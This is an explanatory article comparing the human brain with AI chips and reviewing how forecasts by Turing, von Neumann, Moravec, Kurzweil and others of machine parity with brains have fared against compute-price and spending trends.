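# Brain against electronics: forecasts of when machines will surpass biological intelligence

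## What is being compared, and what would count as winning

Forecasts of when machines will surpass biological intelligence compare the human brain, about 1.35 kilograms of tissue that evolution produced, with the electronic computer, which engineers have been improving since the 1940s. Researchers have based their forecasts on the falling price of computing, estimates of how many operations a brain performs, the energy each system needs, the cost of training AI models and, more recently, how well AI systems do tasks that people are paid to do. Their dates differ by decades. They disagree partly about facts, such as how much computation a single synapse performs, and partly about what "surpass" means, because a machine can be far faster than a brain and still use far more energy, or beat every living person at one task while being unable to attempt another. The forecasts concern what a machine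 can do, how fast, and with how much energy and money, and none of them depends on whether it is conscious.

### The brain

A neuron, or nerve cell, keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane, and signals from other neurons change that voltage. If it crosses a threshold, the cell produces a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond and runs along the axon, a fibre leading away from the cell body. The axon's branches end at synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There the spike usually releases a chemical that raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A neuron's spikes vary in timing but are all nearly the same size. A brain learns largely by changing the strengths of its synapses.

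The neuron's all-or-nothing spike led to early comparisons with machines. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) recounts that in 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that networks of such devices could carry out simple calculations. A neuron that fires only when two inputs arrive together computes "and", and one that fires on either input computes "or". Real neurons are more complicated, because one cell may have thousands of synapses, and the effect of an input can depend on where it lands and what arrived a few milliseconds earlier.

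The usual estimate for the number of neurons in the human brain is 86 billion. *The uniqueness of the human brain* places 16 billion of them in the cortex, the folded outer layer. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) traced the total to a 2009 study of four male brains and calculated that such a small sample only narrows the average to between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same technique, gave 61 to 73 billion. This uncertainty hardly matters for forecasting, because the whole range spans less than a factor of two and other quantities are uncertain by factors of ten or more.

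*The quantum mitochondrion and optimal health* puts the number of synapses at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ and cites evidence that a synapse can take at least 26 distinguishable strengths. Recording one of 26 strengths takes 4.7 bits (a bit is one yes-or-no choice), so the synapses together could hold between 58 and 580 terabytes.

Neurons are slow. McCulloch wrote that they sometimes reach 200 spikes a second but usually average about 20, and more recent estimates of the average are lower. In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives 120 metres a second as the top speed of a signal along an axon. Neurons also use little power. According to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, the brain needs about 20 watts. That is still 20 to 25 per cent of the body's energy, although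 the brain makes up only 2 per cent of the body's mass.

### The chip

A transistor is a switch in which a voltage at one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. A few transistors make a logic gate, and thousands make a circuit that multiplies numbers. A clock signal keeps the circuits in step, and at each tick the result of one stage moves on to the next. Bostrom puts the clock speed of a microprocessor at about 2 gigahertz, or two billion ticks a second.

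Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many arithmetic circuits that work at the same time. NVIDIA's current Rubin GPU, for example, has 336 billion transistors, according to the company. An AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights, which are loosely analogous to synaptic strengths. To run the model, the chip repeatedly multiplies the model's inputs by the weights and adds up the results. Engineers therefore measure such chips in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (FLOPs) that a chip does per second.

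A chip does more operations per second when each number has fewer digits, so its computing power has no single value. For Rubin, NVIDIA lists 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on 4-bit numbers in a mode that skips some of the values, 4 × 10¹⁵ on 16-bit numbers without skipping, and 3.3 × 10¹³ on 64-bit numbers. The highest figure is about 1,500 times the lowest, which equals 21 years of growth if computing power doubles every two years. A forecaster who compares a chip with a brain therefore has to say which figure they are using.

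Memory has two measures, capacity and bandwidth. Capacity is how much data the chip holds, which is 288 gigabytes for Rubin. Bandwidth is how fast the data reaches the arithmetic circuits. NVIDIA's specification sheet gives 19.2 terabytes a second, and its technical description gives up to 22. At 19.2, the chip needs 15 milliseconds to read its whole memory once. A language model writes a small piece of text at a time, and the chip has to fetch weights again for each piece, which is why NVIDIA describes text generation as limited by memory. To keep its circuits fully busy on 16-bit numbers, Rubin would have to perform about 400 operations on every number it fetches. A synapse stores its strength in the place where it applies it, so the strength doesn't have to be fetched.

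Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives a power draw of 2.3 kilowatts per chip. NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips implies 2.5 kilowatts per chip, including a share of the power used by the other equipment.

| | Human brain | One Rubin chip |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | about 86 billion neurons, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses | 336 billion transistors |
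| Rate | up to about 200 spikes a second per neuron | about 2 billion ticks a second (Bostrom's figure for a microprocessor) |
| Signal speed | up to 120 m/s | up to 300,000,000 m/s over optical links |
| Memory | 58 to 580 terabytes, at 4.7 bits per synapse | 0.288 terabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | no agreed equivalent | 19.2 to 22 terabytes a second |
| Arithmetic | disputed | 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (16-bit), 5 × 10¹⁶ (4-bit) |
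| Power | about 20 W | about 2,300 W |

The brain's entry for arithmetic is disputed because neurons do not operate on decimal numbers, so any figure in FLOP/s depends on how their activity is converted. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives at least 10¹⁷ FLOP/s by one definition, but warns against taking the analogy with digital computers literally. The memory row depends heavily on how many chips are compared with one brain. A single Rubin chip holds a few hundred to a few thousand times less than the brain's synapses might. The 40,000 chips in the 100-megawatt data centre hold 12,000 terabytes, about twenty times the upper estimate for a brain, but draw five million times its power.

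### Turing's forecast and von Neumann's figures

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the first well-known forecast in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, one human and one machine, and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with about 10⁹ bits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

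Turing based the storage figure on a judgement about the brain, whose capacity was then estimated at 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He favoured the lower end, supposed that most of the capacity held visual impressions, and thought that a billion bits, about half of what the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contained, would be enough for conversation. The computer then running at Manchester stored 165,000 bits, although 10⁷ was already practicable. Machines were already fast enough, since their counterparts to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells did.

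The remaining problem was programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and reckoned that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish the job, producing roughly a billion digits, enough to fill the store. Since that seemed too slow, he proposed writing a simpler program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. The earliest forecast in this field therefore depended little on hardware, and its fifty years were mostly an allowance for finding the right program.

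No program met the standard by 2000. Language models met it about 25 years later, using far more than a billion bits of storage. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) calculate in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that the weights of the Chinese model Kimi K3 would fill about 1,094 gigabytes in a compressed format, nearly 9,000 times what Turing allowed. But Kimi K3 can do much more than hold a five-minute conversation, so a billion bits may still be enough for the task he had in mind.

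John von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped design some of the first electronic computers, compared the hardware of brains and computers directly. Klara von Neumann recalls in her preface, which appears in MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*, that Yale invited him in early 1955 to give a series of lectures the following spring. He died before finishing the manuscript, which Yale University Press published in 1958 as *The Computer and the Brain*.

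The book compares a neuron with a vacuum tube or transistor of the day. The electronic component was faster by a factor that von Neumann put at 10⁴ to 10⁵. A neuron needs about a hundredth of a second before it can respond normally again, while the component needed between a millionth and a ten-millionth. The brain had a larger advantage in size and energy use, a factor of 10⁸ to 10⁹ in each. It fitted some 10¹⁰ neurons (the estimate then current) into a litre, while one transistor with its surroundings took up 10 to 100 cubic centimetres. It ran on about 10 watts, or a billionth of a watt per neuron, while a transistor used a tenth of a watt. Von Neumann divided the brain's advantage by the machine's and concluded that, for equal volume or equal power, the brain's components could perform about 10⁴ times as many actions in a given time.

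He attached two cautions to that ratio, and both still apply. Many slow parts cannot always replace a few fast ones, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. And if a neuron responds to particular combinations of inputs, the synapse may be the right unit to count, which would raise the brain's total by a factor he guessed at 10 to 100. The choice of unit greatly affects the comparison with Rubin, whose 2,300 watts spread over 336 billion transistors come to about 7 billionths of a watt each. The brain's energy advantage per component has shrunk from a factor of a hundred million or more to about thirty if one counts neurons, but it is still in the tens or hundreds of thousands if one counts synapses.

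Von Neumann also estimated the brain's memory, arriving at 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits by assuming that every neuron takes in 14 bits a second for 60 years and that nothing is ever truly lost. Bostrom cites an estimate of about 10⁹ bits for what an adult brain stores, which is eleven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) lower. The count of synaptic strengths falls in between. All three are called "memory", but the first measures everything that enters a brain, the second what a person retains, and the third what the synapses could hold.

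### Bostrom's list of digital advantages

By 2014 the machine's lead in speed had grown. Bostrom, setting 200 hertz against 2 gigahertz, made it seven orders of magnitude. Speed heads the list of ten advantages that AI Impacts reproduces, and Bostrom draws a consequence from it: whatever a brain does in under a second, it does in about a hundred successive steps at most. It has to do very many things at once, and it handles long chains of dependent steps badly. (A clock tick and a spike are not equivalent, of course. One spike can reflect the combined effect of thousands of synapses.)

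Four more of the ten concern hardware. Electronic signals travel faster than nerve signals, which allows a larger system to act as a unit. Bostrom calculates that a brain must be smaller than 0.11 cubic metres for any two of its parts to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, whereas an electronic system could be as large as a dwarf planet. The skull and the body's energy supply limit the number of neurons, while the owner of a computer can add processors. Computer storage can also be expanded, whereas human working memory holds only four or five items. Transistors are also more reliable than neurons and do not tire after a few hours.

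The other five advantages concern software. Programmers can edit a program and test the change, which is far harder with living tissue. They can copy it, with its skills, as often as the hardware allows, whereas every human child starts from the beginning. Copies that share a goal avoid many of the conflicts that trouble human organisations. They can also pool what they have learned, though Bostrom notes that this requires a common format, which not all systems share. Geoffrey Hinton later developed the idea of pooling into a separate argument. Finally, designers can add specialised modules for tasks such as engineering, as evolution gave people one for vision.

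These are reasons to expect that machines could eventually go far beyond brains, but they don't indicate when. Bostrom wrote at the time that the brain's computing power still compared favourably with that of digital computers. The list is also one-sided, because none of the ten items is about energy efficiency or learning from few examples, where the case for the brain is strongest.

### Different ways to win

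The simplest comparison is of operations per second. A machine reaches hardware parity when it can do as many as a brain is estimated to do. Sotala uses a somewhat fuller baseline, a minimum hardware configuration with roughly the processing power and memory of a human brain, and counts anything beyond it as an advantage for the machine. Forecasters like hardware parity because chip performance follows fairly regular trends. But a computer that has reached it may have no useful program to run, the difficulty Turing foresaw.

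Performance parity is the point at which a machine does a stated set of tasks as well as people do. It can come before hardware parity if programmers find methods that need less computation than the brain's, or long after it if they do not. Whether a machine has reached parity also depends on which tasks are chosen. The widest set includes all the work that people do, including physical work, and a machine that matched people on 99 of every 100 of those tasks would still fall short of parity by that standard.

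Energy per operation and cost per task are also separate measures, and they can give different results even between two chips. Ibarra and colleagues report that Rubin, in early tests, produced up to 5.4 times as much text per megawatt as the previous generation but only 5 times as much per dollar, since each chip costs more to own. The difference is far larger between chips and people, because a machine can be cheaper than a person while using many times the energy. A brain uses about half a kilowatt-hour a day, worth a few cents, but hiring a person costs far more. An employer compares the wage for a finished piece of work with the price of the chip time it takes (about $3.57 an hour to own and run a Rubin, by the same analysis), plus the cost of checking the result.

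Brains and machines can also be compared on sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. NVIDIA bases one of its projections for Rubin on a model that trains on 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which language models handle text. Von Neumann put sixty years at about 2 × 10⁹ seconds. A person who took in one word every second of that time, without sleeping, would meet two billion words, or one for every 50,000 tokens in the model's training. That ratio is very large, but it overstates the difference by an unknown amount, because words are only part of human experience and a child inherits a brain that evolution has already shaped.

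Chess showed that these measures can give very different results. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games. It examined some 200 million positions a second, while Kasparov could consider perhaps a few. The machine won on performance at that one task under match conditions, and forecasters later used the result as evidence of how much computing a brain does. But it needed cabinets full of processors and used far more power than Kasparov's brain, which ran on 20 watts. Its engineers, with help from grandmasters, had put in much of its chess knowledge by hand, while Kasparov had acquired his by study and play. It could not have played draughts without a new program, or talked about the game afterwards. Turing's sample questions for the imitation game include requests for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move, and Deep Blue could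 have supplied only the chess move.

### What a forecast has to specify

Turing's forecast specifies the test, the kind of judge, the length of the conversation, the pass mark and an approximate date, so people who disagree about the nature of thought can still agree on whether it came true. However, Turing does not specify how many interrogators are enough or how skilled the human player should be, and "about fifty years" is imprecise. His companion forecast in the same paragraph, that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, is much harder to score because he gives no measure of educated opinion.

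A forecast of hardware parity needs an estimate of the brain's operations per second, a numerical precision for the machine's operations, and a choice of machine, which could be one chip, whatever a fixed sum buys, or the largest computer in existence. That choice can shift the date by decades even when expectations about the technology stay the same. A forecast of performance parity needs a list of tasks and a comparison group, since the average adult, the working professional and the best expert in the world set very different standards. It also needs a required success rate, limits on time and money, and a rule on whether systems that exist only in a laboratory count.

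A forecast needs a probability too. Someone who gives an 80 per cent chance of parity by 2030 has not been refuted if 2030 passes without it. The usual way to judge such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The 80 per cent forecast would score 0.04 if parity arrived by 2030 and 0.64 if it did not, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time, so a forecaster has to average less than that to show any skill. The average is informative only over many forecasts, and the best-known predictions about brains and machines are mostly single dates with no probability.

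## Moravec and Kurzweil: dates from the price of computing

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts of when computer hardware would match the brain's processing power. Each estimated how many operations the brain performs per second, plotted how much computing a fixed sum had bought over time, and extended the line until it reached the estimate. Kurzweil's figure for the brain is about a hundred times higher than Moravec's, which explains most of the difference in how their forecasts have fared.

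### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from a piece of nervous tissue whose job engineers had already learned to imitate. The retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, has about 100 million neurons and processes the image before anything reaches the brain. Each of the million fibres in the optic nerve carries signals about one small patch of the image, indicating a difference in light between neighbouring points (an edge) or between one moment and the next (a motion). The retina handles about ten such images a second. Robot vision programs of the time needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or motion, so Moravec could multiply:

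- 1 million detections × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions per image
- 100 million instructions × 10 images a second = 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second)
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000, the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second

The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the weakest. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, and the brain as 1,500 cubic centimetres. A retina of a full square centimetre would make the ratio 30,000, so his figure of 100,000 assumes one about a third of that size. Comparing neuron counts gives a ratio of only 1,000, with 100 billion in the brain and 100 million in the retina. Moravec preferred volume because evolution can as easily make one large neuron as two small ones from the same materials and energy, and a large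 neuron with many synapses may do the work of dozens of small ones.

Anders Sandberg, who commented on the paper alongside Robin Hanson in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), doubted that the retina was typical. It is flat and highly regular, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do more computing per unit of volume. Sandberg also made his own estimate, treating the cortex as 10⁸ columns of neurons, each connected to 1 per cent of the others. Allowing 100 spikes a second on every link and one instruction per spike, he arrived at 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He thought that counting neurons would also raise Moravec's estimate, but by Sandberg's own numbers it would lower it. Moravec conceded that the retina might mislead in either direction. Evolution may have packed more computation into it than into other tissue because vision matters so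 much, or less because it has to be thin and transparent. He rejected counting spikes because the same final result can take very different numbers of them.

A strength of the method is that it starts from what a piece of tissue accomplishes, so it doesn't require a theory of how neurons work. When another commentator, Paul Hughes, objected that protein structures inside each neuron might also compute, Moravec could answer that the retina's output already included any such contribution. However, the estimate applies only to very efficient programs. It allows each neuron 1,000 instructions a second, which Moravec admitted was probably too few to simulate one. He had in mind programs that reproduce what an assembly of about a thousand neurons does, without modelling the neurons. Later researchers, notably Joseph Carlsmith, have used the retina comparison as one method among several.

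Moravec checked his figure of 100 million MIPS for the human brain against chess. Ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position, so a general-purpose computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue and Kasparov played at nearly the same level, so the two figures are consistent if Kasparov could effectively apply one thirtieth of his brain's computing power to chess. Moravec found this plausible for probably the best player ever.

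The check is weak because nobody has measured that efficiency, and a different brain estimate could have been made to fit by assuming a different fraction. It also depends on how well Deep Blue's program used its hardware. Paul Christiano later compared Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer chess championship, with a modern program. He reported in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay attacking forecasts of this type, that better software would have won that championship with about 50 times less computing. A similar saving for Deep Blue would mean that a 60,000 MIPS machine could match its performance, and would put Kasparov's efficiency at about 1 in 1,700.

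For memory, Moravec assumed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes (100 terabytes). He noticed that this gave the brain one megabyte per MIPS, the ratio that computers had kept since the 1940s, and took the agreement as support for both estimates. But computers had kept that ratio because customers wanted machines that could run through their whole memory in about a second, and AI chips no longer follow it. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that 16-bit performance had doubled every 1.43 years, but memory size and bandwidth only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. NVIDIA's Rubin chip has about 1/14,000 of a megabyte of memory per million 16-bit operations per second.

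### Why Moravec waited for a $1,000 machine

By this estimate, the largest supercomputers of 1998, at a few million MIPS, were within a factor of a hundred of a human brain's computing power, and Moravec expected their successors to pass it within a decade. He did not expect anyone to use them for AI, because they cost tens of millions of dollars and physicists needed them for simulations that nothing else could do, while millions of people were available to do human work inexpensively. He thought a humanlike machine would make economic sense only when the computer running it cost about $1,000.

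The remaining question was when $1,000 would buy 100 million MIPS. Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998) plots the power and cost of 150 computers from 1900 to 1997. Computing power doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year by the late 1990s. A personal computer in 1997 provided a little over 100 MIPS, about a millionth of what Moravec thought was needed to match a brain. A millionfold increase takes 20 doublings, which would end in 2017 at one doubling a year, in 2027 at one every 18 months, and in 2037 at one every two years. Moravec wrote that suitable computers would appear in the 2020s, and in homes before 2030, so his forecast allowed for some slowing but not for a return to the pace of the 1970s.

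He took warnings about the end of chip progress lightly, because engineers had given similar ones in the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on a chip measured 3 micrometres, and progress had then sped up. He expected components based on quantum interference to begin taking over soon. They did not, but chip designers found other ways to make progress. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute much of the recent gain to circuits specialised for the matrix arithmetic of AI, numbers with fewer digits, and faster memory placed close to the processor.

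The $1,000 threshold is hard to defend on Moravec's own terms. Grace (2015), of the forecasting project AI Impacts, pointed out that a $1,000 machine that runs 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour. A machine that could replace a worker paid $50 an hour would be worth buying at about $1 million, a price that Moravec's trend reaches roughly a decade earlier. David Villa had made a related objection in 1998, that if $20 million bought a machine near human intelligence, $30 or $40 million might buy one beyond it, which would be worth far more than one additional person. Moravec replied that the true cost would be hundreds of millions, that nobody with such a budget believed in AI, and that waiting was cheaper anyway, since the computing power available grew only linearly with spending but exponentially with time.

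Companies later acted in line with Villa's view. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes machines with more than 100,000 AI chips and hardware costing billions of dollars, and reports that the computing used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010.

### What *Mind Children* predicted

Moravec had published an earlier version of the argument ten years before, in *Mind Children* (1988), and its readers disagree about what he predicted. He estimated that the retina performs a billion operations a second and scaled this up by the number of neurons to ten trillion (10¹³) for the whole brain. In *The Universal Robot* he described this as the power of ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers.

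Moravec's book opens with the forecast that robots with human intelligence would be "common within fifty years", or by 2038, in a sentence quoted by Kirkus Reviews (1988). He gave earlier dates for the hardware. A humanlike computer would require ten trillion operations a second, and if the rate of improvement continued, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would provide that much before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Two other forecasts of human-level AI have been attributed to the book by treating these hardware dates as dates for intelligence. Yudkowsky's essay gives about 2010, and Christiano quoted Moravec's sentence about hardware in reply. Others give 2028, based on the words "Human equivalence in 40 years" on page 68.

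Moravec (2004) added to the confusion in *Robot Predictions Evolution* by recalling that he had predicted a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030, when the figure in the book is $1,000. He also reported the result of the supercomputer forecast. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than ten trillion operations a second, at least five years earlier than forecast and well below the forecast cost.

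Moravec's recollection also shows why his dates moved. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could, in about ten years, connect a million chips and reach a trillion operations a second, which was then his estimate for the brain. By the end of the decade he hoped for the resources of a weapons laboratory and allowed about 20 years. By the mid-1980s he had given up on a dedicated supercomputer and was waiting for prices to fall. His brain estimate rose tenfold between 1988 and 1998, when he switched from counting neurons to measuring volume, but the date hardly changed because prices were falling faster than he had assumed. In 2009, as Grace notes, he thought that cost reductions had slowed and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years.

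Moravec continued to predict that humanlike abilities would arrive later than the hardware. In *Rise of the Robots* he expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual capabilities by 2040. In the 1998 paper he compared human abilities to a landscape that computers are gradually flooding. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within another half century, by about 2048.

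### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Kurzweil proposed what he calls the law of accelerating returns to explain the price curve. Each technology follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first and then quickly, and as it levels off, the pressure to find a replacement grows. Computing moved in this way from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and then integrated circuits. In his account, computing as a whole grows exponentially or faster, because success attracts investment that speeds up the next round. Kurzweil expected integrated circuits to reach their limits by about 2020 and proposed three-dimensional chips and carbon nanotubes among their possible successors.

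In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on a hundred trillion connections each performing 200 per second. He expected a supercomputer to match this in 2009 and a $4,000 computer to match it in 2019. In 2029, he expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a thousand brains (all prices in 1999 dollars). He also expected machines to pass the Turing test routinely by then, though people would still argue about how machine intelligence compared with human intelligence.

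*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gives a slightly lower estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations a second for reproducing what the brain does, and up to 10¹⁹ for copying a particular person's brain in detail. Kurzweil put the brain's memory at 10¹³ bits, about an eightieth of Moravec's figure. He expected a supercomputer to match the brain by 2010 and $1,000 to buy the same capacity by around 2020. By the mid-2020s, he thought, brain scanning would yield a working model of human intelligence, and by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test. He dated the "singularity" to 2045, when machine intelligence would be about a billion times more powerful than all human brains combined and would transform human life. He kept both 2029 and 2045 in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

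Theodore Modis, who studies growth curves, objected that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential and that the whole process should eventually level off. Kurzweil's answer depends on a new technology arriving each time an old one reaches its limits. By his count this had happened four times, but four cases are too few to establish a law, and the theory does not explain why a successor should arrive on schedule. The neuroscientist David Linden disputed the step from hardware to intelligence, arguing that data about the brain may accumulate exponentially while understanding grows only linearly.

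### What $1,000 buys now

The research group Epoch AI has calculated how much performance buyers got for each dollar they spent on AI chips from 2023 to 2025. It multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, which allows it to compare chips that work at different precisions. The result converts to Moravec's units as follows:

- 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations a second per dollar at the end of 2025
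- × 1,000 dollars = 1.4 × 10¹⁵
- ÷ 16 bits = about 9 × 10¹³ operations a second on 16-bit numbers
- counting each operation as one instruction = about 90 million MIPS

Moravec's threshold was 100 million MIPS. At Epoch AI's trend rate of 49 per cent a year, $1,000 could buy that much computing by the spring of 2026. US consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so $1,000 in 1998 dollars could buy it around the start of 2025. Grace converts MIPS to FLOP/s using real computers' scores on both measures. That conversion puts 100 million MIPS at only 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which $1,000 could already buy in early 2023. All of these dates fall within the decade that Moravec named.

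Kurzweil's threshold of 10¹⁶ calculations per second is still about 110 times what $1,000 buys. If the price trend holds, $1,000 will buy that much in about 2037, some 17 years later than he forecast. Counting 4-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones reduces the shortfall to a factor of about 30.

| Forecast | Threshold (operations a second) | Price | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million | before 2010 | reached by 2004 |
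| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 | by 2030 | reached before 2023 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 | 2020s | reached about 2025 or 2026 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | any supercomputer | by 2010 | reached in 2011 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $4,000 | 2019 | missed; about 30 times short at the end of 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | around 2020 | missed; about 110 times short at the end of 2025 |
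| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | $1,000 | 2029 | on trend, about 20,000 times short |

The score makes Moravec's forecast look slightly better than it is, because nobody can buy these chips for $1,000. An H100, NVIDIA's leading chip of 2023, still sold for about $26,000 in 2025, so the calculation counts one twenty-sixth of a chip running at its theoretical top speed and leaves out the cost of the server. Moravec predicted a home computer, which is a stricter test and has three years left to run. He also specified 100 terabytes of memory, whereas a $1,000 share of an H100 includes about 3 gigabytes.

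Both men also overestimated how fast the price of computing would fall. In an earlier study of graphics processors, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar had doubled every 2.46 years, and it puts the doubling time for AI chips since 2023 at 1.7 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that release prices for NVIDIA's data-centre chips doubled about every five years. Combined with their doubling time of 1.43 years for 16-bit performance, this implies that performance per dollar doubled about every two years. None of these rates is close to the yearly doubling of the late 1990s. Moravec's date held because he had left room for a slowdown and because his estimate of the brain's computing power was low; with Kurzweil's estimate, he would have missed it too.

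### Whether capability came with the hardware

Language models began to meet Turing's standard for a five-minute conversation in about 2025, around the time $1,000 could buy Moravec's 100 million MIPS. But the price of a single brain's worth of computing did not decide when the models arrived, because they were trained in data centres that cost billions of dollars. xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Epoch AI, and a machine running at Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 160,000 years to perform them.

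In 1998 Moravec predicted that large computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, would do the learning, and that manufacturers would copy the results into many cheaper machines. He was right about this division of labour but underestimated the difference in computing power.

Moravec's order of difficulty has partly held up. He expected machines to master theorem proving before social interaction, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that a quarter of the mathematics preprints posted in August 2026 acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4 per cent in April, and that 6 per cent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Progress in conversation fits his order less well, because he placed social interaction among the last abilities machines would master. Machines have also not matched people across ordinary office work. Epoch AI's *Our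 latest work* includes a test from November 2026 in which six models, among them Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Moravec's dates for full human ability, which range from 2038 to 2048, cannot yet be tested.

Kurzweil's 2029 date for the Turing test is also still open, and it looks much better than his hardware dates. Since he expected the hardware to come first, a roughly correct date for the test would count against part of his reasoning. The source of the software also counts against it. He thought detailed brain scans would supply the software, but developers obtained it by training networks on enormous quantities of text, with little help from neuroscience.

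### How fast AI computing is growing

The amount of computing that exists depends on spending as well as price, and recently spending has contributed more to its growth. In October 2026 Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the rate had been about sixfold. They saw signs of a further slowdown, but these were not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations, since NVIDIA had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin. Performance per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year, so spending must have grown about 1.7-fold a year to account for the rest. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August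 2024.

This growth brings one of Kurzweil's forecasts closer to coming true. He wrote in 2005 that machines would do more computing than all living human brains by the early 2030s. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, companies had bought AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s by early 2026. Each H100 does about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so together they match 150 million brains by Moravec's estimate, but only 1.5 million by Kurzweil's. The world's population of eight billion is about 5,000 times the second figure. Epoch AI puts the latest yearly growth in total capacity at 2.6-fold, and at that rate the machines would catch up in about 2035. Kurzweil's forecast of total computing would then be a few years out, compared with about 17 years for his forecast of its price, because he underestimated how much people would spend.

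But spending can't keep growing faster than the economy forever. If it levelled off, computing would grow only as fast as prices fell, and the same increase would take about 21 years instead of nine.

### Hardware is not software

The oldest objection to all these forecasts is that a fast computer without the right program is not intelligent. Moravec replied that AI research had stalled from 1960 to 1990 because the computing power available to it had not grown. Computer prices fell about as fast as the funds available to each researcher, so AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS throughout, first on machines costing millions and finally on cheap desktops. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. Computer vision seemed to improve with the hardware. One MIPS was enough to track a white line,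 10 to follow a complex grey patch, 100 to follow a road, and 1,000 to perceive a three-dimensional space coarsely.

Hanson, an economist, asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one available to anyone. If it depended on the typical machine, funders could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depended on the best machine, Moravec needed evidence about the best machines between 1960 and 1990, but he had given figures only for typical ones. Hanson also suspected a selection effect. Chess, vision, speech and handwriting were the fields where progress had tracked hardware, and many AI researchers had avoided them because they thought them limited by computing. They had instead chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and there was no particular reason to expect faster chips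 to help with those.

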